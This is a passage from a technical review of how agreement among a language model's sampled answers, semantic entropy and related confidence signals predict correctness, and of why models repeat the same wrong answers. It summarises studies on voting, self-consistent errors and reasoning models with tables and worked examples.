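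Some methods lack even the narrow kind of independence. To save computing time, engineers sometimes interrupt a model several times during a long chain of reasoning, prompt it for an answer each time, and stop it once several of these answers match. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested this on 1,500 chains that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote for MATH-500 problems. At the first point where three answers in a row matched without a hedging word such as "wait", the answer was correct 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the same chains ran to the end. On one problem, the model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. The matching answers all come from one line of reasoning, so they show only that it hasn't yet led to a different answer.

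### Choosing an answer and deciding whether to trust it

People use agreement among a model's answers to a question both to choose the most frequent answer and to decide how far to trust it. Wang and colleagues proposed both uses. They found that agreement correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer.

Choosing the most common answer works if that answer is usually correct, while using agreement among samples to decide whether to trust it works if agreement is higher on the questions where it is correct than on those where it is wrong. Suppose the most common answer is correct on 90% of questions and agreement is equally high on all of them. Voting is then an excellent way to choose answers, but agreement can't be used to find the 10% that are wrong. If the most common answer is correct on only 30% of questions,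 and those are exactly the ones with high agreement, voting is wrong on most questions, but agreement can be used to find the correct answers.

Other confidence signals also perform differently within a question than across questions. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on nine models and four sets of reasoning questions, using each signal to weight the votes. When a model rated its own response as 0 or 1, the ratings were the best calibrated across questions after rescaling, but within a question they ranked a correct response above an incorrect one only 52.2% of the time. P(True), the probability that the model assigns to the token "1" when asked for that rating, was less well calibrated but ranked the correct response higher 62.3% of the time. A ten-sample vote weighted by P(True) was as accurate as an ordinary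 vote among 18.6 samples on average.

Length-corrected sequence probability was in between, at 59.0%. This is somewhat more favourable than Zenn and Geiping's near-zero within-question correlations, but still a weak signal.

### Semantic entropy

Both uses of agreement require a rule for when two answers match. For numbers and option letters that is easy, but sampled sentences rarely match word for word. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, developed semantic entropy for such free-text answers. The calculation has four steps:

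1. Sample several responses to the question.
2. Compare them in pairs. Two responses mean the same if each one implies the other, given the question. A smaller language model trained to recognise implication makes this judgement.
3. Put responses with the same meaning in one group c and add up their probabilities to get p(c | x).
4. Compute the entropy over groups, SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x).

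Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. If the first two are grouped because they mean the same thing, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy over the groups is 0.33. If every response meant the same thing, there would be only one group and its entropy would be zero.

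Semantic entropy uses more of the distribution than agreement does. If two answers have probability 0.5 each, agreement is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. If one answer has probability 0.5 and ten others have 0.05 each, agreement is still 0.5 but the entropy is 1.84. The higher entropy doesn't clearly count against the leading answer, because by the voting condition that answer is much safer against ten answers at 0.05 each than against one at 0.5.

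In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) applied the method to confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. They also introduced a version that uses each group's share of the samples instead of the summed probabilities, so it works on models whose probabilities are hidden.

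The tests of semantic entropy covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, real search queries and math word problems, with ten samples per question. Its AUROC for telling correct from incorrect answers averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and test. Ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer, averaged 0.691, so grouping answers by meaning raised the AUROC by about 0.10. P(True) averaged 0.698.

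For longer texts, they split 21 short biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. A claim received a high score if the new answers differed in meaning from it and from one another. These scores also detected false claims better than asking the model whether the claim was true.

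The method assumes that the grouping suits the purpose. In one case, several responses dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The program put them in different groups, so it reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. Kuhn and colleagues checked their grouping by hand on 300 responses and found it 92.7% accurate on one test set and 95.5% on another.

Treating the most common answer as correct mainly assumes that wrong answers vary from sample to sample. Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors that a model makes consistently, such as a common misconception it learned. If every sample repeats the misconception, semantic entropy is zero, just as it is when every sample gives the correct answer.

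### Semantic density

Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, so the answers "Paris" and "London" both get 0.33. Qiu and Miikkulainen's semantic density scores each response separately.

To score a response y, their program first collects about ten different reference responses, using a form of beam search that favours variety. A classifier then compares y with each reference yᵢ and estimates the probabilities that the two contradict each other (p_c) or are unrelated (p_n). From these it calculates a similarity,

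k(y, yᵢ) = 1 − p_c − ½ p_n,

which is 1 for equivalent responses, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 0 for contradictory ones. The semantic density of y is the average of these similarities, weighted by the length-corrected probability wᵢ of each reference:

SD(y | x) = Σ wᵢ k(y, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

If the three responses about France have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the classifier makes no mistakes, "Paris" scores 0.9 and "London" scores 0.1.

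The method assumes that a response deserves more trust when it is close in meaning to many probable responses. This extends the voting argument by counting near matches as partial votes. It fails under the same condition as voting, because a common error is also close in meaning to many probable responses. The method also assumes that the model's probabilities are reasonable weights. In two of 28 combinations of model and test set, a rival method that ignores the probabilities did better, and Qiu and Miikkulainen traced this to badly calibrated probabilities.

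In the other 26 combinations, semantic density had the highest AUROC of the seven methods Qiu and Miikkulainen compared. Its scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, against 0.55 to 0.69 for semantic entropy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy, because they scored up to ten different responses to each question, some of them deliberately unusual, and semantic entropy gives all responses to a question the same value, so it can't distinguish correct ones from incorrect ones. They also counted a response as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer exceeded a fairly low threshold, although semantic density kept its lead when they raised the threshold.

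### How well agreement predicts correctness on hard questions

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested plain agreement on GPQA-Diamond and AIME. The data came from a graduate computer science assignment in which 53 students each took a set of questions and asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models each question 50 times at temperature 1. Each student compared two conditions on the same questions: the smallest model (nano) with the middle one (mini), mini with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, or mini with the full gpt-4.1. Ding condensed the resulting 265,000 samples into 5,300 entries, each containing one student's 50 answers to one question under one condition.

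Ding then calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test. The table shows eight of the twelve.

| Test | Model | Mean agreement | Majority answer correct | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 |
| | mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 |
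| | mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 |
| | gpt-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 |
| AIME | nano | 0.39 | 23% | 0.47 |
| | mini | 0.46 | 24% | 0.52 |
| | mini, step by step | 0.61 | 44% | 0.58 |
| | gpt-4.1 | 0.46 | 17% | 0.31 |

These correlations look weaker than they are because correctness has only two values. Even a perfect ranking would give a correlation of about 0.87 when half the answers are correct and no two questions tie on agreement. The lowest and highest correlations convert to AUROCs of at most about 0.62 and 0.87. Agreement was clearly more informative on AIME than on GPQA-Diamond, as expected from the voting argument, since wrong answers can vary more on AIME.

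The full gpt-4.1 had the highest self-agreement on GPQA-Diamond but was no more accurate than gpt-4.1-mini. Its agreement was at least 0.8 on 77% of the questions, and its majority answer was wrong on 48% of those.

The data have several weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions or the dates of the runs. Some GPQA questions may be ambiguous or have wrong reference answers. Ding shuffled the options and found that part of the agreement on GPQA comes from an option's position. The prompts behind the 48% figure didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, whereas the argument for self-consistency is about different derivations reaching the same answer. With step-by-step reasoning, mini's error rate at the same level of agreement was 28%.

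Because records were missing, Ding repeated the comparison of mini and gpt-4.1 on 48 GPQA questions, with one fixed prompt, 20 samples each and logged versions from April 2025. The full model again had higher agreement, 0.89 against 0.82, and both had a majority accuracy of 48%. The rank correlation was again lower for the full model, 0.35 against 0.41, but chance could easily produce that gap in so small a sample. The rerun therefore supports the finding that the full model has higher agreement at equal accuracy, but does not settle whether agreement is a worse guide for that model.

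Agreement was useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the same data, a rule that stopped once a consensus had formed used 19.8 samples per question, compared with 50 for the full procedure, and had the same error rate. Sending low-agreement questions from a cheaper model to a more expensive one worked less well. The best version reached 36% accuracy, while always using mini reached 40%, because the full gpt-4.1 was no better at the hard questions it received.

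### When voting lowers accuracy on most questions

An average over a benchmark can't show how many questions voting harms. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) counted them by comparing the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample on each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. The samples, at least 64 per question, came from two small post-trained models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, at a temperature of 0.7.

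| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, 64 votes | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowers accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |

Voting hurt on most questions but helped slightly on average, because the gains were larger than the losses. The worst-affected question lost 47 points for Qwen, and a few questions gained as much as 66 points. Bahuguna had fixed his predictions in advance for 151 of the questions, and voting hurt on 60.3% and 65.6% of these, above the 33% threshold he had set.

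Someone who knew the best number of votes for each question could reach 48.6% accuracy with Qwen and 44.0% with Llama. These upper limits are somewhat inflated, because Bahuguna chose the number of votes and measured accuracy on the same samples. He then tried to approach them without using reference answers.

An agreement gate draws eight samples, accepts their majority answer if at least six (75%) agree, and otherwise holds the full vote. It scored 36.8% and 31.2%, each a tenth of a point below always voting, while using 63% and 71% of the samples. The gate can hardly score higher than always voting, because the full vote would nearly always return the same answer when six samples agree, and the gate holds the full vote when they don't.

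**An entropy gate** accepts the majority answer of four samples if the model was, on average, certain enough of each token it wrote. It also failed to improve noticeably on the full vote. Bahuguna found that the average reflected how predictable the prose was, rather than how certain the model was of its answer. In a later run with Qwen, a response had about 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer, and the average over the whole response was almost identical to the average without the answer.

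He therefore measured certainty at the answer itself, as the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the next-best letter. Across all questions, this margin exceeded 10 (odds of about 22,000 to 1) in 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones, a difference of 5.8 points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). But when he compared correct and incorrect samples of the same question, the difference was −1.4 points (interval −5.0 to 2.1).

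Even in samples that disagreed with the majority answer to their question, the model typically gave the letter it chose odds of more than 700 million to one. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter. On this reading, whatever distinguishes a good sample from a bad one lies in the reasoning, and the probability of the answer token doesn't show it.

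The margin result comes only from Qwen. An attempted replication on a second model couldn't be evaluated because 29% of the responses hit the length limit. No gate was built from the margin either, so a more elaborate rule might still extract useful information from it.

### How much follows from low accuracy

Bahuguna's headline result follows mostly from how hard the questions are for these models. Qwen's 64-sample vote is correct 36.9% of the time, so its modal answer is wrong on roughly 63% of the questions. Voting lowers accuracy on nearly all of those. The exceptions are questions the model never answers correctly, where accuracy is already zero. From this alone, we would expect voting to harm a little under 63% of the questions, and he found that it harmed 56.6%. For Llama, the same reasoning gives a little under 69%, and he found 65.7%. On a test where the modal answer is correct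 95% of the time, voting could harm only about 5% of the questions.

Ding's 48% also needs to be compared with the overall error rate. The table gives the GPQA-Diamond figures, with the last column calculated from Ding's rounded numbers.

| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong at agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong at lower agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano | 60% | 50% | about 70% |
| mini | 48% | 36% | about 68% |
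| mini, step by step | 42% | 28% | about 62% |
| gpt-4.1 | 52% | 48% | about 65% |

The full gpt-4.1 was wrong on 52% of all entries, so any large group of its answers would contain many errors. Its error rate was still lower when agreement was high, at 48% for entries that passed the threshold and about 65% for the rest. But because 77% of the entries passed, passing was only weak evidence that a given answer was correct. Mini with step-by-step reasoning had a wider gap, 34 points compared with 17, at a similar overall accuracy, so low accuracy can't fully explain why agreement was a weak signal for gpt-4.1.

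Bahuguna's figures for different levels of agreement point the same way. Where at least three quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen's majority answer was correct 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% where fewer than half agreed. For Llama, the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%. Low accuracy alone doesn't explain Llama's flat result, because Qwen was also wrong on most questions, yet its samples agreed more often when its majority answer was right. However, Llama's accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its high-agreement group had only 35 questions, so that group's true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower. Bahuguna doesn't explain why agreement fails to predict correctness and leaves this as an open problem.

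## Wrong answers that a model repeats

Voting works when a model's wrong answers vary from sample to sample. A systematic error violates this condition because the model keeps favouring one wrong answer. In the extreme case, called a self-consistent error, every sample gives the same wrong answer, so voting can only return that answer.

The number of samples and the temperature affect whether all the samples agree. Tan and colleagues drew fifteen samples at T = 0.5, and called a wrong answer inconsistent if any sample differed in meaning from the greedy response. Suppose the wrong answer is a single token with probability 0.80 and the right answer has the other 0.20. At T = 1, all fifteen samples would be wrong 3.5% of the time. At T = 0.5, the wrong token's probability rises to 0.94, and all fifteen would be wrong 40% of the time. So a model can make a self-consistent error even when it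 assigns the right answer a fair amount of probability. The definition also leaves out errors that appear in, say, twelve of fifteen samples, although these would win the vote too.

### When wrong answers scatter

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a case where the wrong answers differed each time. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. If such guesses were spread evenly over the 364 wrong dates, any two would have a 1 in 364 chance of matching.

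A popular misconception, however, can lead a model to repeat the same wrong answer. For example, many people wrongly believe that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. If the training text repeats this claim more often than its correction, this wrong answer is far more probable than all the others, and most samples will contain it.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured how common each kind of error is in 16 open models on several multiple-choice tests. They varied the prompt instead of drawing random samples, and counted an answer as stable if two versions of the prompt led to the same option at least 80% of the time. On TruthfulQA, most errors were stable. On Med-HALT, a test with medical exam questions, many more answers changed with the prompt.

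One Med-HALT question is about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the options, the base model Llama3-8B switched between answers, while its post-trained version kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark would have scored both models as equally wrong. Models can also differ in this way across a whole test despite having similar accuracy. Llama2-13B-Chat and the post-trained Llama3-8B both answered about 35% of Med-HALT questions correctly, but shuffling the options changed Llama2-13B-Chat's answer on 61% of the questions and the post-trained Llama3-8B's on only 31%.

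Part of the extra instability on Med-HALT, compared with TruthfulQA, may come from the test procedure. Ganesh and colleagues reordered the answer options on Med-HALT, but on TruthfulQA they reordered the worked examples that precede the question. If a model prefers options in a certain position, only reordering the options would change its answers for that reason.

In Ding's data, stable errors also occur on hard science questions. On 28% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who ran the question, even though the students wrote their own prompts. "Confidently wrong" means that at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were correct. A few of these questions may have faulty reference answers. On AIME, confident errors often had no single stable wrong number.

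So the premise that errors scatter holds only for some questions, and this affects what a correctness signal can detect. Ganesh and colleagues tested four signals, including entropy and the average probability per token. On TruthfulQA, none of them differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers, but all four differed between stable and unstable ones. The paper concludes that such methods detect consistency rather than correctness, but this is too strong for the other two tests in its main comparison, where three of the four signals also separated correct from incorrect answers.

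### Falsehoods in the training text

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors come from misconceptions in the training text or from biases that supervised training introduces, but they did not test this, and nobody has traced the errors in their data to a source. Other researchers have examined possible sources one at a time, mostly using other models and questions.

The best-known source of repeated wrong answers is false text in the training data. In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that larger models were less truthful on TruthfulQA than smaller ones, and thought that making models bigger was unlikely to solve the problem. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) classifies this result as "unwanted imitation" of the training text. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training has since reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. TruthfulQA's results are consistent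 with models copying falsehoods from their training text, but showing that the text causes the wrong answers would require changing it and testing whether the answers change.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote facts about 50 pairs of invented people and continued training the last four layers of three existing models on them. Some facts were true of both people in a pair, but the text linked one such fact to one person more often than to the other. The larger this difference in frequency, the more the models later favoured the person linked to the fact more often. On a log-probability scale, the preference rose from 0.01 with equal frequency to 0.56 with the most unequal frequency for Ministral-3, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 for Llama-3.2. This shows that frequency in the text shifts a model's preferences, even when the text contains nothing false.

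*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on Facebook posts that inflated the number of people charged with deliberately lighting fires from 24 to 183. It then asked the models for the number and checked whether the answer fell on the wrong side of two thresholds, 50 and 100. Models trained on the false posts were wrong in 86 of 96 checks, compared with 68 after neutral text and 48 after corrected text. The false posts clearly increased the errors, but the high error rate after neutral text shows they weren't the only cause.

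During training, the number of replies that gave the exact figure of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, while the number of failed checks rose from 78 to 86. The models had mostly stopped repeating the false number but still gave numbers that were far too high. Samples would therefore have agreed less often on the exact number, but nearly all would still have supported the same wrong conclusion about the thresholds. Whether errors count as scattered can depend on whether answers are grouped by exact number or by the conclusion they support.

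These experiments show that training text can cause stable errors, but they don't measure how many errors in ordinary use it causes. Tong and colleagues give a rough indication by checking what a model knows and sampling its answers repeatedly. They attribute 47.6% of errors on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to wrong knowledge, compared with 5% to 9% on three tests that depend more on reasoning. They used different rules for each test, so the gap is approximate.

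### Shortcuts and option positions

A model can also give a wrong answer to a question whose correct answer it has learned. *HACK* (2025) examined such errors and found that models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of cases, depending on the model, the prompt and how certainty was measured. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found a share of about 20% in one setting.

For example, Tong and colleagues asked a model which musician was with Warner Bros. Records but not associated with the All-Stars, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. One possible explanation is that the training text links the record label more strongly to Clapton, and that this link outweighed the condition that rules him out.

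To test how much single phrases affect a model's answer, the researchers replaced the internal representation of a keyword with an average one. This strongly shifted the model's preference between two candidate answers, by about as much when the original answer was correct (0.50) as when it was wrong (0.45). A strong association between a phrase and an answer is therefore not in itself a sign of error. Such associations often lead to the right answer, which is presumably why training produces them.

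Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, deliberately built such a shortcut. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth city and employer, and tied surnames to attributes with an adjustable strength ρ. At ρ = 0 a surname carried no information about the attribute, and at ρ = 1 it determined the attribute. A real-life example would be guessing a Russian birthplace from a surname ending in "kov".

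When the researchers asked about people who weren't in the training text, the models guessed confidently if the association was strong. As ρ increased, confidence signals and classifiers trained on the models' internal states became much worse at detecting made-up answers. Models trained to reply "I don't know" about unknown people did so less often when ρ was high. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with a hundred million.

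The evidence from real models is weaker. With ten samples per question, GPT-5 and three other models repeated the same answer more often when the things named in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. But correct answers should also share more articles with their questions, so the models could have been more consistent because they knew the answers. Stronger evidence comes from the two smaller open models, for which methods for detecting errors became less accurate as this overlap increased. The experiments with invented people show that shortcuts can cause confident errors, but how often they do so in deployed models is still conjecture.

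On multiple-choice tests, a model may also repeat an answer because it tends to choose options in certain positions. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA-Diamond questions, 12 for each correct letter. Both gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini chose option D only about 15% of the time, regardless of its text, while an even spread would give 25%. The majority answer kept the same content across the shuffled versions for only 35% of the questions with gpt-4.1-mini, and for 56% with gpt-4.1. A model that can't work out the answer could therefore still give the same one repeatedly by favouring one letter.

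Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling. A position preference doesn't readily explain this, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters before the shuffle. With only 48 questions, chance may account for some of the drop. The models might also have seen the questions during training with the options in their original order.

### Errors from fitting the text well

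Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make some errors even if its training text contains none. Their argument turns generating text into a yes-or-no task:

1. Mix valid responses from the training text with an equal number of random errors.
2. Use the language model to classify them, by calling a response valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.
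3. A model that rarely generates errors would have to do well at this task. If valid responses and errors are impossible to tell apart, the model must therefore also generate errors.

In the simplest version, the result is

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid responses. The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability that the model and the training text give to the responses the model classifies as valid. Basic training tends to keep δ small, because otherwise the model could fit the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

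Suppose a birthday appears nowhere in the text and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, one of which is valid and 364 of which are errors. Each date has a probability of 1/365, which is not above 1/364, so the model classifies them all as errors. It is therefore wrong on the valid half of the mixture, a misclassification rate of 0.5. The formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess at a birthday is wrong.

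For facts that follow no pattern, the paper links the error rate to the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, one would expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen.

This theorem is about how many errors a model makes, not whether it repeats them. In the birthday example, a well-calibrated model has to spread its guesses over many dates, so its wrong answers vary between samples, and low agreement among them would reveal the errors. The theorem therefore explains inconsistent errors better than self-consistent ones.

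Kalai and colleagues also discuss errors that arise because a model is poorly suited to its task, and the model can repeat these errors. Their example is an old type of model that predicts each word from the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it can't distinguish the sentence that needs "her mind" from the one that needs "his mind". If it always writes "his mind", it will get the sentence about the woman wrong every time.

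Current models can have milder forms of this problem. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the answer is 1. One likely reason is that the model receives the word as four tokens rather than as letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that benchmarks encourage guessing. Nine of the ten they reviewed score answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" never gets credit. Varying guesses doesn't raise the expected score either, because always giving the most probable guess maximizes it. Training for such scores could turn varied guesses into one repeated guess, but the paper doesn't test this.

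### Larger models and self-consistent errors

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be the same in every sample.

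Some of this happens because larger models are more consistent in general. If a small model gives the same wrong answer in 12 of 15 samples, the error counts as inconsistent, but if a larger model gives that answer in all 15, it counts as self-consistent. A majority vote would fail in both cases. Faulty reference answers could also contribute, since a better model would more often repeat the true answer and have it marked wrong.

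*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that, among models with similar medical knowledge, those that applied concepts more consistently also reproduced known clinical mistakes more often. But within a single model, the concepts it applied most consistently didn't have more mistakes.

Tan and colleagues built two test sets to see whether common signals could detect self-consistent errors. Each set had correct answers and only one kind of error. The table shows the AUROCs for Llama3.1-8B on SciQ.

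| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average log-probability per token | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's own internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Of the three signals that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. Across four models and both sets of questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The drop follows almost directly from the definition, because self-consistent errors have zero entropy and no correct answer can have less. At best, all the correct answers also have zero entropy and the AUROC is 0.5. If some correct answers have higher entropy, they look less trustworthy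 than the errors and the AUROC falls below 0.5.

The other signals' weaker results are more informative, because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't guarantee them. A probe is a small neural network trained on labelled examples to predict, from a model's internal states, whether its answer is correct. Even the probe did worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones, so the internal states for self-consistent errors also look more like those for correct answers.

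### Checking with a second model

Different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure comes from a single pair of models, and Llama3.1-70B is much larger, so it probably answers more questions correctly. Ding found considerably more overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on GPQA-Diamond.

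Tan and colleagues used this difference to detect errors. They gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, and trained a second probe on the second model's internal states as it processed them. The final score was a weighted average of the two probes' scores, with the weight chosen on separate validation data. The second model doesn't have to generate any text, so the check takes less compute than drawing more samples.

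Adding a second model improved the detection of self-consistent errors in all sixteen comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.88 with Llama3.1-70B as the second model. The probe on the larger model reached 0.87 alone, and with Qwen2.5-72B the best weighting gave the first model no weight. Much of the gain from a large second model may therefore come from its greater knowledge. The results with small second models are better evidence that probes on different models miss different errors. The probe on Llama3.2-3B scored 0.81 alone, below the first model's 0.83, but combining the two gave 0.85.

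### The same model with reasoning on and off

Models that reason at length before answering are usually more accurate, but they also differ from other models in size, data and training. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models, of 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. The study also included four other models. It drew eight samples per question at a temperature of 0.6 on 1,171 questions, for a total of 74,944 across all models and modes.

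Its main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index for the question is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose two of eight samples are correct, four give the wrong answer B, and the other two give the wrong answers C and D. Six samples are wrong, so the index is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.40. It would be 1 if all six gave B and 0 if all six differed. Althoubi averages the index over questions with at least two wrong samples.

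The table also shows the share of questions the model mostly got wrong, meaning at most three of its eight samples were correct. AMC is a set of competition problems somewhat easier than AIME's, and MMLU-Pro has general multiple-choice questions with ten options.

| Test | Model | Collision index, reasoning on | Collision index, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off |
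|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| | 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| | 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
| | 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| | 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.748 | 0.601 | 15.0% | 21.4% |
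| | 32B | 0.771 | 0.590 | 11.4% | 18.6% |

With reasoning on, wrong answers coincided more often in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect, ten independent comparisons would all show an increase only about once in a thousand times. These comparisons involve only two models, so they aren't fully independent, and four of the ten differences could individually be due to chance. A fixed preference for option positions can't easily explain the increase, because the weights were identical with reasoning on and off, and the increase also appeared on the three tests without options.

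Reasoning lets the model solve many more questions, so the remaining wrong answers come from fewer and probably harder questions, which weakens the comparison. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 25 questions with at least two wrong samples when reasoning was on and 117 when it was off. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only questions on which both modes produced at least two wrong samples. This excluded AMC with the 32B model, where only seven questions qualified. In all nine other comparisons, the index was still higher with reasoning, with a median increase of 0.124, compared with 0.133 in the original analysis.

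This control makes it unlikely that the choice of questions explains the whole effect, but it doesn't show why the effect occurs. Reasoning might lead different derivations to the same mistake. Or it might just remove careless errors, which differ from one attempt to the next, and leave the misunderstandings that recur. Faulty reference answers could also contribute.

Althoubi also counts distinct answers. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave 339 with reasoning and 522 without. The count is weaker evidence than the collision index, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will produce fewer distinct answers even if its errors are just as scattered.

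### What concentrated errors do to voting

On MATH-500, voting achieved about the same share of the possible improvement with reasoning on as with it off, although more concentrated errors should make voting less useful. Going from one sample to a vote among eight raised the 8B model's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off, and from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning on. The second gain was smaller (1.6 points against 5.0), but there was also less left to gain (5.2 points against 15.6), so voting achieved about 32% of the possible improvement with reasoning off and 31% with it on. The average was 25.0% for the study's four reasoning models and 24.9% for its four non-reasoning models. On the other four tests together, voting achieved a larger share for the reasoning models, at 16.3% against 9.1%.

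Althoubi attributes this to two opposing effects of reasoning. It makes wrong samples more likely to agree, which harms voting on questions where most samples are wrong. But it also makes such questions rarer, reducing their average share from 36.9% to 13.6%.

The drop in mostly wrong questions is well established, but it is largely the same finding as reasoning raising accuracy. It is less certain that reasoning harms voting. On questions where some but fewer than half of the samples were correct, the vote was still correct 9.8% of the time with reasoning models and 14.4% with the others. Reasoning models had few such questions, so this difference could be due to chance.

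Agreement also became a slightly worse guide to whether an answer is correct. With reasoning, its AUROC on MATH-500 fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the 8B model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the 32B model. On the other tests, it fell from 0.869 to 0.805 and from 0.893 to 0.830. Agreement remained a useful signal in both modes, which the paper's title somewhat obscures.

### Confidence signals don't rescue the vote

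When most samples agree on a wrong answer, the model's confidence in them might still be lower than its confidence in the correct samples. A vote weighted by confidence could then select the correct answer. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five tests, for a total of 280 combinations. None was significantly better than a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons. Before correction, five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the fourteen expected by chance.

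The weighted and plain votes returned the same answer in 98.5% of cases. In the rest, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so the weights may carry a little information, but far too little to change overall accuracy. The study didn't test methods that discard samples instead of weighting them.

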